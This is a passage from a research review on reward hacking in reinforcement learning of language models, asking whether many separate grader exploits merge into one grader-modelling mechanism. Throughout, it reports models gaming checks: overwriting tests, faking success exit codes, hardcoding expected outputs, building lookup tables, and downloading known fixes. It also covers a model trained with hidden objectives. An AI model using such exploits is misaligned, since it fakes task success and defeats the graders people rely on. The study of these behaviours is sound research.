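Language models begin with broad knowledge from text, so they could need far fewer tasks to learn a shared solution than networks trained from scratch. There is little evidence on what they learn as training continues. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, in 1,516 environments. Each environment contained office tasks, such as paying approved invoices in an accounting application, built from reusable parts. The paper then tested saved copies of the model on AutomationBench, a set of 600 business tasks in applications that the training environments did not use.

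The model solved 37.6 per cent of the test tasks before training. By step 40 it was solving between 38.3 and 41.3 per cent, and it stayed in that range while the training reward kept rising. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model kept fitting its training environments after it had learned what transfers. At least in this run, longer training did not turn what the model learned in separate environments into a broader skill.

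This is weak evidence about exploits. It comes from one training run, and the gains on the test were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The later increase in reward could have come from the model learning the training applications without exploiting the grader. A model that had become better at inferring what graders reward might also show no improvement on AutomationBench, if that skill did not help with the benchmark's tasks.

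Other published counts are difficult to compare because developers use "environment" to mean different things. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams with copies of itself, and counted a whole family of tasks as one environment. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on coding, terminal and office tasks, and reported the numbers of task types and individual tasks.

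| Work | Broad groups | Individual tasks used in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| *LegoEnv* | 45 kinds of check in the full collection of 5,465 tasks | 1,516 |
| *Avalon-M1* | 147 environments | 30,509, out of about 2.2 million available |
| *Maco-RL* | 4 task types | 21,538 over two stages |

The Maco-RL run had about 14 times as many individual tasks as the LegoEnv run, but they fell into far fewer broad groups than the tasks in either of the other two runs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also reports using a substantially broader range of environments and getting better results than its predecessor in software engineering and tool use. NVIDIA expanded the training data at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to breadth alone. Researchers deliberately trained Hacker-Opus in 80 exploitable environments.

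### Environments that share a grader

Since one exploit can work on every task that shares a flawed test program, the raw number of tasks overstates how varied the training is. A standard measure of diversity gives a rough idea of the correction. If a share pᵢ of the training tasks uses grader design i, the effective number of designs is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 environments use the same test program and the other 100 are split evenly among ten different designs. There are eleven designs, but the effective number is about 1.2. The ten rare designs still put some pressure on the model to learn about graders in general, but most of the reward comes from the common design.

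The number of distinct environments in a set of tasks also depends on the exploit. A routine that forces an exit code of zero is the same in every coding task, but to copy the expected outputs from a test file, the model has to read each file because the outputs differ. A thousand tasks that share a test program might therefore count as one environment for the first exploit, while giving the model a thousand chances to practise reading tests.

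The experiment on handwritten characters is a reasonable analogy. With the total number of pictures fixed, adding new characters preserved the general strategy better than adding new versions of the same characters. Adding tasks under an existing grader may be more like adding new versions than adding new characters.

Jiang and colleagues built 4,662 environments and found that 28 per cent never produced a successful attempt. Around half of these failures came from checks that required something the task had not specified. The 997 repairs addressed 33 root causes, or about 30 repairs per cause, because many environments had been assembled from the same kinds of check. These faults made honest work fail and were not exploits, but an exploitable gap in a shared check would spread across environments in the same way.

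Such faults can also reward grader-modelling. When a check requires a detail that the instructions leave out, a model that has learned what such checks usually require has an advantage over one that only follows the instructions. Jiang and colleagues repaired the faults they found, but a developer who does not test for them could leave many in place.

### What happens when developers repair graders

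In real training runs, developers find and remove exploits, which the experiments with fixed tasks leave out. During the 200-step Avalon run, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code. Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for signs of exploits, such as efforts to read grader files or large groups of attempts with exactly the same score.

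Many of the 305 fixes dealt with crashes, broken tasks or other faults. The table lists the main kinds of exploit, and some repositories had more than one.

| Exploit | Example | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback on failed attempts named the hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant answers | Printing "error" for every program earned three-quarters of the best honest score | 16 |
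| Handing over the work | A server supposedly written in Rust simply started one written in Python | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The project's version history contained the finished fix | 14 |
| Lookup tables | A compiler contained stored outputs for the public test programs | 2 |

Repairs favour grader-modelling over separate exploits more strongly when a model is slow to learn new exploits. Suppose a developer repairs an environment every L training steps, and the model needs T steps to learn each new exploit. The exploit then earns reward in a fraction 1 − T/L of the steps. If T is 10, and a grader-modelling mechanism works 60 per cent of the time without relearning, separate exploits do better only when repairs are more than 25 steps apart.

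The affected Avalon repositories received about 2.7 fixes each, or one every 75 steps on average. With T at 10, a separate exploit would earn reward in 87 per cent of those steps and would still do better. But a run with many environments visits each one less often. If the model practised in a given environment only once every five steps, it would take 50 steps to learn the exploit, which would then earn reward in only a third of the 75 steps between fixes. Separate exploits therefore lose more reward to each fix as the number of environments grows. These values are only illustrative, especially since many of the fixes did not concern exploits.

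The way Avalon selects environments could strengthen the effect. Its training software chooses environments more often when their average reward is rising or falling. If a repair stops an exploit from working and the reward suddenly drops, the model would therefore practise more in that environment. With the published settings, one sharp drop could raise an environment's selection weight by up to about 50 per cent if its reward had previously been steady.

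Zarov and colleagues report that when they closed one route to an exploit, the model often found another. In one set of software tasks, they removed the later fixes from the version history. A subsequent audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions, the model downloaded the project or its fix from the internet instead. The average score in those sessions was 0.58, compared with 0.05 in the rest.

In a compiler task, the grader also ran altered copies of the test programs to catch stored answers, but the alterations changed only names and spacing. One agent built a lookup table that ignored both. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. When the researchers changed the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6 per cent of them.

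The table fits the particular weakness of the check, as it would if the agent modeled its grader, but the agent could also have reached this design by trying things until the score went up, or from ordinary programming knowledge about how to compare two pieces of code. Downloading a known solution is even weaker evidence of grader modeling, because it could be a universal exploit. Neither case shows that training had merged earlier exploits into one mechanism. Comparing early and late copies of the model on the same newly repaired graders would be more informative, particularly if the late copy found new exploits faster without being better at programming in general.

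Repairs also reduce the reward for grader-modelling when they leave nothing to exploit. Zarov and colleagues came to prefer fixes that remove a whole class of exploits, such as generating new test programs for every submission. A stored table is useless against such a grader, and a model that understands the grader correctly will conclude that it has to write a working compiler. Repeated repairs therefore favour grader-modelling over separate exploits most strongly when each repair closes a known exploit and leaves another open.

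## Whether training a large language model favours the cheaper solution

A solution's greater efficiency can change what a language model learns only if something in training responds to it, as weight decay does in small networks. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes weight decay too, but at published settings it typically shrinks the weights about 10,000 times less per step than in a small network that groks.

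### How far weight decay shrinks an unused weight

In the usual version of weight decay, each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps and λ sets the strength of the decay. After T steps, a weight that receives no other push has shrunk to a fraction

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}$$

of its original size. A small network that groks might train for 10,000 steps with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The exponent is then −10, and almost nothing is left of the weight.

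Language models need much smaller learning rates. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which trained models to operate computers and software tools, used η = 0.000001 and λ = 0.1. *CoRe-Code* (2026) trained models to plan and write programs with the same learning rate, weaker decay and at most 150 steps. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) froze the original weights of an eight-billion-parameter model and trained small added networks, called adapters, at a higher learning rate.

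| Run | η | λ | Steps | Share of an unused weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network that groks | 0.001 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| *OpenClaw-RL* settings, with an assumed length | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.999 |
| *CoRe-Code*, longest run | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 150 | 0.9999985 |
| Ward and colleagues, adapters only | 0.000167 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.997 |

The last row is based on a constant peak learning rate, although the rate fell during the run. If each of the 200 steps contained four smaller updates, the share left would still be about 0.987.

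Longer runs would make little difference. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps. At the OpenClaw-RL settings, 8,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by 0.08 per cent, and halving it would take about seven million steps.

Developers can't just raise the learning rate either. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. Their runs lasted 400 steps at a rate of 0.000003. To halve an unused weight over such a run, the weight decay coefficient λ would have to be about 580.

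At the CoRe-Code settings, weight decay may have no effect. Each step should multiply the weights by 0.99999999, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that number to 1.

Weight decay is also a poor measure of how large a change an exploit requires in a pretrained model. In a network trained from scratch, decay penalises a circuit by the size of its weights. Reinforcement learning makes small changes to existing weights, and decay acts on the totals. If training moves a weight from 0.02 to 0.02001, the square of the weight rises by 0.0000004, almost entirely because the weight was already large compared with the change. A move to 0.01999 would lower the penalty. The penalty for an exploit therefore depends mainly on whether it pushes the existing weights towards or away from zero. Adapters avoid this problem because they start with no effect on the output and decay acts only on them.

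### How long the shrinking takes to begin

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, explain mathematically why weight decay acts so late. They describe training as a continuous movement of the weights w:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w$$

The first term lowers the training loss F, and the second is weight decay. When λ is small, the first term dominates until the network fits its training data. Many settings of the weights usually fit the data equally well, and they form a continuous surface. The first term is zero on that surface, so only decay moves the weights there. If decay moves them off the surface, the loss rises and the first term pushes them back. The weights therefore slide along the surface towards smaller values, at a speed proportional to λ.

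The proof shows that this slide begins after a time of order 1/λ, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η. That is roughly 1/(ηλ) steps.

In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues hid half the entries in a 20-by-20 table of numbers built from three underlying patterns, then trained a model to fill them in. With λ = 0.001, the predicted time was about 1,000. The model fitted the visible entries by about time 1, began to lose its extra patterns around time 100, and had recovered the true table by about time 10,000.

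1/(ηλ) is 10 million steps at the OpenClaw-RL settings and 100 million for CoRe-Code. Even if the slide began at a tenth of the predicted time, as in the table experiment, a run of 8,000 steps, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would complete less than 1 per cent of the steps needed to reach it at the OpenClaw-RL settings.

These figures are only a rough guide, because the proof requires the weights to settle at a finite size. They do in regression, where the network predicts a quantity, but when a network can classify every example perfectly, they don't settle, because they can keep growing to make the answers more confident. Grokking can occur without weight decay in such cases, but Boursier and colleagues cite work by Lyu and colleagues in which it came much later and less sharply without it. The proof also doesn't cover Adam, an algorithm that rescales each weight's steps and is usually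 used to train language models.

### The push that remains once an exploit works

Grokking also needs a training signal that continues after the model's answers are correct. Reinforcement learning might seem to lack one, because a successful exploit can't get more than the maximum reward.

Suppose a model uses a working exploit with probability p and every other attempt fails. The exploit's logit z determines p through the sigmoid function. Supervised training on examples of the exploit would minimise −ln p, while a policy-gradient method would maximise the average score, which here equals p. The pushes on z are

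$$\frac{d\ln p}{dz} = 1-p \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

Many developers use a policy-gradient method called GRPO, which makes several attempts at each task and compares their scores. An attempt's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

$$\hat{a} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

where r is its score, the mean and standard deviation are those of its group, and ε is a tiny constant. If every attempt in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero.

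| p | Supervised push | Policy-gradient push | Groups of eight with unequal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.8% |

The two pushes differ by a factor of p, so they are nearly equal once the exploit is reliable. When the exploit is rare, with p around 0.001, they differ a thousandfold, which is the exploration problem.

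At p = 0.99, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain only successes and give no push. The other groups make up for this because dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the advantages. Averaged over all groups, the push on z is roughly 0.025, about two and a half times the ordinary policy-gradient push. The push stops only when the exploit is so reliable that the rest of the run contains no failures.

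Adam further complicates the comparison because, as Ward and colleagues note, it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If gradients shrink equally in all environments, the updates may hardly shrink. But an environment where an exploit is nearly perfect still loses influence to environments where the model often fails.

Training strengthens any circuit that makes success more likely, whether it is a separate exploit or a mechanism that models the grader. The main difference from grokking is therefore what happens to the less efficient circuit. In modular addition, weight decay removes it, whereas a language model trained with almost no weight decay can keep both circuits.

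### KL and length penalties

Other parts of training, such as the KL penalty, can favour one solution over another, though not always the one with the smaller weights. If the reference model did something in a fraction q of attempts and the trained model always does it, the KL penalty is at least β ln(1/q).

Suppose β is 0.01, as in OpenClaw-RL, and the reference model reasons about the grader in writing once in 1,000 attempts. A model that always does so loses at least 0.069 points, where full marks are 1. A model that always uses an exploit the reference model used once in ten attempts loses 0.023. Reasoning about the grader would have to score 0.046 points higher than the exploit to make up the difference.

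The KL penalty applies to every attempt in every environment, so using one mechanism in 1,000 environments does not reduce it. The penalty favours whatever the reference model already did more often, which could be separate exploits or reasoning about the grader.

Many developers leave out the KL penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) set its coefficient, β, to zero, citing earlier findings that the penalty can be harmful when the reward is exact. Miahi and Belilovsky also omitted it. The outputs may stay close to the reference model's even without the penalty. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026), on a model for images and video, measured a divergence that stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps without one.

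A length penalty subtracts points for each token the model writes. At 0.0001 points per token, 500 tokens of reasoning about a test script reduce the score by 0.05 points. This penalty is small while the reasoning raises the success rate, but it matters more once every attempt succeeds.

Suppose eight attempts succeed, four with the reasoning and four without. Those with it score 0.95 and those without it score 1, so the standard deviation is 0.025. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which gives the shorter attempts an advantage of about +1 and the longer ones about −1. The advantages would be the same if the shorter attempts had succeeded and the longer ones had failed, so training discourages the reasoning just as strongly, even though the scores differ by only 0.05.

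The formula implies that even a small length penalty could become the main pressure on exploits that already receive the maximum reward. The penalty would favour exploits that a cue triggers directly. It would not penalise a grader-modelling mechanism that works only in the activations, because such a mechanism adds no text.

### Adapters, repeated data and interference

Limiting how much a model can change during training should favour one shared mechanism over many separate exploits. A low-rank adapter imposes such a limit by leaving a large weight matrix unchanged and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, an adapter of rank one, the lowest rank, trains 10,240 numbers instead of about 26 million.

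In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrowly harmful data makes it misbehave much more broadly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigate this effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied it using rank-one adapters on only nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Training very few parameters can therefore change a model's behaviour broadly.

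The rank-one experiment doesn't establish that the broad change needs less space than a narrow one, because it doesn't compare the two. To test that, researchers would have to train one model to misbehave only on the original topic and another to misbehave everywhere, then compare the size of the weights at equal strength.

Larger adapters would put little pressure on exploits to share parameters. Ward and colleagues added two adapters to their eight-billion-parameter model, each with 28.3 million parameters. Even if each exploit took 10,000 parameters, one adapter would have room for 2,830 separate exploits.

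Repeating data gives the model more practice at each environment-specific exploit, but it also gives a slower general mechanism time to form. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* used about 7,500 problems some 20 times each, with eight attempts per use, or about 150 attempts at each problem. By comparison, modular addition took around 10,000 passes through its training questions. In so short a run, the extra practice at separate exploits probably matters more.

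Circuits in one network can also interfere with each other. For example, a model that learned to force an exit code of zero in one environment might start doing so in environments with a different grader, where it would reduce reward. A thousand exploits form 499,500 pairs that could interfere, so a mechanism that first identifies the grader should become more advantageous as the number of environments grows. But a model could also avoid the interference more simply, by learning better cues for when to use each exploit.

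In one of their small experiments, Ward and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model to sort lists of numbers, but on half of the prompts it could also earn reward by copying the list unsorted. In one version, the only cue that copying would earn no reward was that the list began with its largest number. The model copied on every prompt and never learned to sort, even though it lost reward by copying those lists.

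### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and related preference training. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001, including 86 per cent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised training left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. A KL penalty had little effect on these figures.

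Much of this apparent preference for economical solutions comes from rounding. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although about 99 per cent received a non-zero gradient. At their learning rate, a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 typical steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed. The training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which such steps add up. At the OpenClaw-RL settings, weight decay alone would need about 39,000 steps to change a rounded weight.

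Rounding may not be the whole explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning updates tend to overlap with the principal weights less than chance would predict. These are the weights most closely tied to the main directions of a pretrained weight matrix. On this account, rounding makes the pattern more visible but doesn't cause it.

Neither pattern shows how many mechanisms the changed weights contain. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes had nearly full rank, meaning they extended in almost every direction available to each matrix. This would be unexpected if training had added only a single compact circuit, but tiny changes add as much to the rank as important ones, so the finding doesn't rule out such a circuit.

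If training favoured one cheapest solution, separate runs might end up making similar changes. The evidence is mixed:

- In two runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance, according to Mukherjee and colleagues.
- *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the directions of the changes and found that separately trained reinforcement learning models did not converge on shared directions, as supervised models did.

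Both can be true, because two runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* also found that the share of changed weights grows as training continues. Consolidation might free some weights, but counting the weights that differ from the starting model might not show this, because the changes made for an exploit can remain after the model stops using it.

### Arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb

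Research on arithmetic looks more directly at circuits in a large language model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four models with no special training in arithmetic. They concluded that the models combine many rules of thumb rather than following a general procedure or storing every answer.

For example, when Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes all answers in that range more likely. Another might respond when the first number is even. Each neuron adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they usually make it the highest.

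The researchers found the relevant parts by swapping in activations from a different sum. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to explain most of the model's performance on one operation. A classification procedure matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a recognisable rule. Accuracy on the sums a rule applied to was 95 per cent, and it fell by an average of 29 percentage points when the researchers disabled all the neurons for that rule. The effect on other sums was smaller.

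Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. They examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved between training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, and the final step, 143,000. The rules already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in the earliest copy. Disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero in every copy. The collection of rules changed gradually, and the neurons that remained in it to the end supplied about 79 per cent of the rules' total contribution in earlier copies.

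This is fairly good evidence that long training doesn't always replace a collection of partial solutions with a general one, even when a short general procedure exists. About 500,000 additions use whole numbers and have results up to 1,000, so storing each answer would take a lot of capacity. The model avoided most of that storage by using rules that each cover many sums. Exploits could similarly remain a set of partly general circuits.

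Arithmetic is a small part of what a language model learns from text, and imperfect answers may increase its training loss only slightly. These models also read several digits as one token, which makes it harder to learn the column-by-column method that people use. The results come from pretraining, and a reward for exact answers might discourage the rules that fail more strongly than pretraining does.

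### Whether different exploits share parameters

Ward and colleagues tested gradient routing, a method for removing exploits after training. They gave Qwen3-8B a number game and had it return both a solution and the function that tested the solution. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, deleting the rule that each number must be used once, or substituting an easier problem.

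The researchers added two adapters, called "retain" and "forget". A monitor recognised only the replaced tests. Attempts it flagged updated only the forget adapter, and all others updated both. After training, the researchers removed the forget adapter.

With both adapters in place, the model replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of attempts. Without the forget adapter, its overall rate of cheating was 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. But the two kinds of cheating that the monitor could not recognise had never become common during this training, so their absence after the forget adapter was removed is not evidence that they shared parameters with test replacement.

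The researchers got better evidence by giving the models programming problems with visible tests, where they could cheat by writing the expected answers into their code. The original model cheated this way in 8.8 per cent of attempts and the trained model in 30.8 per cent. Removing the forget adapter lowered the trained model's rate to 7.6 per cent. Something in that adapter had therefore encouraged a kind of cheating that the model could not have practised in the number game.

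The transfer was narrow. The programming problems used almost the same prompt format as the number game. When the researchers tried five formats that differed more, the increase persisted in one, where the model could see the tests but not edit them. In the other four, the trained model's cheating rate stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's. A general habit of making visible tests pass would explain these results just as well as a mechanism that models the grader.

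Six small environments also gave mixed results. In one, the 135-million-parameter model earned extra points for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed one of the words. Removing the forget adapter suppressed both the words the monitor caught and the one it missed. But in a similar environment with addition problems, swapping which words the monitor could detect left the model cheating about 60 per cent of the time.

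Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why undetected cheating can disappear along with the detected kind:

- A model that already earns reward by one method has less reason to discover another.
- The forget adapter may already make the undetected cheating likely, so training on it changes the retain adapter less.
- An undetected attempt may strengthen features already in the forget adapter instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter.

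Only the third directly requires different exploits to use the same features, and the researchers call their evidence for it weak. In exploratory experiments, gradient sizes did not differ clearly between the two adapters, although they had in earlier work. The forget adapter is also large enough to hold several independent circuits, and removing it would disable all of them at once.

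## Language models trained on purpose in exploitable environments

Several research groups have trained language models in environments whose graders they knew to be exploitable, then tested the models in environments outside the training set. The exploiting usually transferred to some extent, but the amount varied widely. Most of the results fit more than one explanation of what the models had learned.

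In 2024, Nishimura-Gasparian and other researchers ran an early test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote four sets of training questions with flawed scoring rules, some of which rewarded sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In each round, the model wrote five answers to a question, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one. After 15 rounds, the model exploited flawed scoring 2.6 times as often on four other sets of questions. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on an email task to 19 points on a task about choosing between two programs. The model also referred more often in its written reasoning to how its answers would be evaluated. The researchers suggested that training on several exploitable tasks most strongly reinforces reasoning that works on all of them. But the questions were multiple choice, so the model never had to invent an exploit. Denison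 and colleagues also found in 2024 that reinforcing some exploits could lead to more harmful ones.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for a similar effect in ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared four pairs of open models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. Across eight test environments, the trained models exploited flaws between 32 and 170 per cent more often. The average increase was 301 per cent on coding tasks and 43 per cent on other tasks, such as customer service and sales. The training data had included mathematics and coding problems, so the models may mostly have learned habits suited to familiar kinds of task. Part of the increase also came from greater ability, because the untrained models often made too little progress in the more complex environments to exploit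 anything.

The same researchers varied how much six models reasoned before acting. More reasoning should increase exploiting if models work exploits out, but might reduce it if they exploit out of habit. All six exploited more at the high setting than at the low one, though the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one environment where extra reasoning reduced exploiting. Two Claude models exploited at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting. Both habit and deliberate reasoning therefore seem to produce exploits.

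Exploiting can also spread between tasks that look different. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model only to cheat on code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. The effects were largest when training covered both of these and a third exploit, writing long answers for graders that prefer them.

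The paper also tested whether a detector for one kind of exploit could detect another. Detectors scored 0.75 to 0.77 when transferred between sycophancy and long answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when transferred to or from cheating on code (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Cheating on code also formed a separate cluster in the internal representations the paper analysed. The behaviour had spread between exploits whose internal representations still looked different. This pattern could come from partly general circuits, or from a shared tendency to cheat that triggers separate exploits.

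The difficulty of the new task limits how much transfer a test can reveal. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three models that had learned to cheat in a small test environment also cheated on harder LeetCode programming problems. Cheating accounted for 10 to 14 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests, a smaller share than on an easier set of problems.

### Ability and willingness to exploit

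A model may not exploit a new grader because it can't find the flaw or because it doesn't look for one. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates the two. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checking program. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a particular comment, while others were difficult for the best open coding models. Every problem description contained hints about the flaw, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

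EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed about the same ability, each finding about 35 per cent of the new exploits when the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen exploited less than 5 per cent.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. In only a few cases, a model found an exploit only after fine-tuning. Much of what looked like a general ability to exploit new graders was therefore present before training, which mainly made GPT-OSS more likely to use it.

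Reinforcement learning produced much less exploiting. EleutherAI tried many versions with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and exploiting rose very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked for it. In one run it rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that rise was spurious because some honest but faulty attempts passed the weaker checks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models' inclination to exploit tends not to transfer from one coding problem to the next. If that is right, poor transfer can keep exploits from becoming common in the first place, so the question of whether they merge would not arise.

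### A model that followed descriptions of its grader

The clearest example of one rule behind many exploits comes from a model first trained on documents about its grader. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented news stories, company memos and paper abstracts that described 52 errors reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate, even where it was inappropriate, and scored answers lower if they recommended seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning.

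The finished model also exploited the five errors that it had only read about. After reading the documents, the model still exploited errors at about the original rate until the second stage of training began. Models that received the rewards but skipped the documents exploited errors far less. Two other ways of choosing the five held-out errors gave similar results.

In another test, the researchers described new reward-model errors in the prompt. The model received several news articles, one of which reported that reward models rated blocks of code highly, and then answered a question about a different article. It sometimes included an unnecessary block of code. To rule out simple suggestibility, the researchers also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. The trained model followed the supposed preferences of reward models more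 often than those of the other groups. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed almost no such difference, either in its original form or after training on the documents alone.

The model's behaviour depended on what it had just read about its grader, so forty-seven memorised habits would not produce this result. But the model never had to infer from its scores what the grader checked, because the documents identified the grader, listed its errors and attributed them to a single invented Oxford study. This would make both the fixed cost C and the cost per grader *a* small in the earlier cost formula. The model also learned about graders before it received rewards, so it had little opportunity to develop unrelated exploits first.

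*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing shared internal machinery. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, but used pairs of answers to train the model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, instead of using reinforcement learning. This generalized to the held-out errors better than training on high-scoring answers alone.

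The researchers then analysed the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One feature was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. These were all exploits from the documents, and the feature also responded to the documents themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a common mechanism for its exploits.

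A feature can be active during an exploit without causing it. To show that this feature caused the exploits, researchers would have to disable it and check whether they all stopped. In the original Llama model, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms and machine learning writing. It might therefore signal an out-of-place technical detail, or anything the model learned from the documents. In Anthropic's version, one team of auditors also found a feature that was active when the model switched abruptly to an exploit. Many related features behaved similarly, so that model's exploits may not depend on any single one.

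### A toolkit of tricks

Developers don't normally tell a model about its graders' errors. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) describes training GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning without telling either model that exploits existed. Yudelson and Ivanov adapted several existing coding environments and built others with particular flaws.

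Previous experiments had generally used between one and three exploits that worked every time. Yudelson and Ivanov wanted their models to have to examine each task, so they wrote synthetic coding tasks that ran their tests in many different ways. The tests had only one feature in common, an exit code of zero only on success. The researchers expected no single exploit to defeat them all.

GPT-OSS and Kimi both found an exploit that worked on every task. They replaced a system program that the tests relied on with a dummy that always reported success. This exploit did not become the dominant one, although the researchers think it might have with longer training. GPT-OSS more often overwrote the tests or their data, or read the expected outputs and returned them. Neither method worked on every task. Kimi most often hardcoded the expected outputs.

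GPT-OSS usually began by thinking about how to solve the problem, then remarked that it could cheat and considered various ways to do so at length. Sometimes it tried an honest solution first and turned to exploits when that failed, which avoids most of the losses from needless cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi say explicitly that it was going to cheat.

In new environments, the trained models attempted exploits much more often than the untrained ones and succeeded more often. In one of these environments, a model could calculate faster by using more processors than it was supposed to. GPT-OSS instead did long calculations before the timer started and reused the results while it was running. The researchers had not expected this solution, but their list of exploits from training also includes calculating answers before a timer starts, so the model may have applied a trick it already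 knew.

Other environments produced surprisingly little exploiting:

- In a maze task, the model could find the file that contained the reward function and see how to exploit it. On the few occasions when it looked, it succeeded, but it often made little effort to look.
- In a number-guessing task, both models took the highest-scoring action when they came across it, but they seldom explored enough to do so.
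- One task resembled part of the training so closely that the researchers expected the models to succeed every time, yet they failed to exploit it.

In the transcripts, models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. At other times they misunderstood what would earn reward. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of transferable tricks and some inclination to use them instead of doing honest work. They argue that a general drive to seek reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be exploited.

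A simple calculation shows how far a toolkit can carry. Suppose a model knows ten tricks, each of which has an independent 20 per cent chance of working in a new environment. A model that tries all ten has an 89 per cent chance of success, since

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A model that stops after one trick succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. A toolkit of tricks can therefore work in most new environments even if the model cannot infer what the grader checks, and persistence alone can cause large differences in success.

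The uneven results are moderately good evidence for a toolkit of separate exploits. But a model that tries to satisfy its grader may still be poor at finding out what the grader checks, and Yudelson and Ivanov accept that limited ability explains some of the shortfall. They also used a slight length penalty, which may have discouraged the models from exploring. A later test by Højmark and colleagues complicates the toolkit interpretation. The trained GPT-OSS model responded much more strongly than the original to what it believed graders preferred, though the change in Kimi was far smaller.

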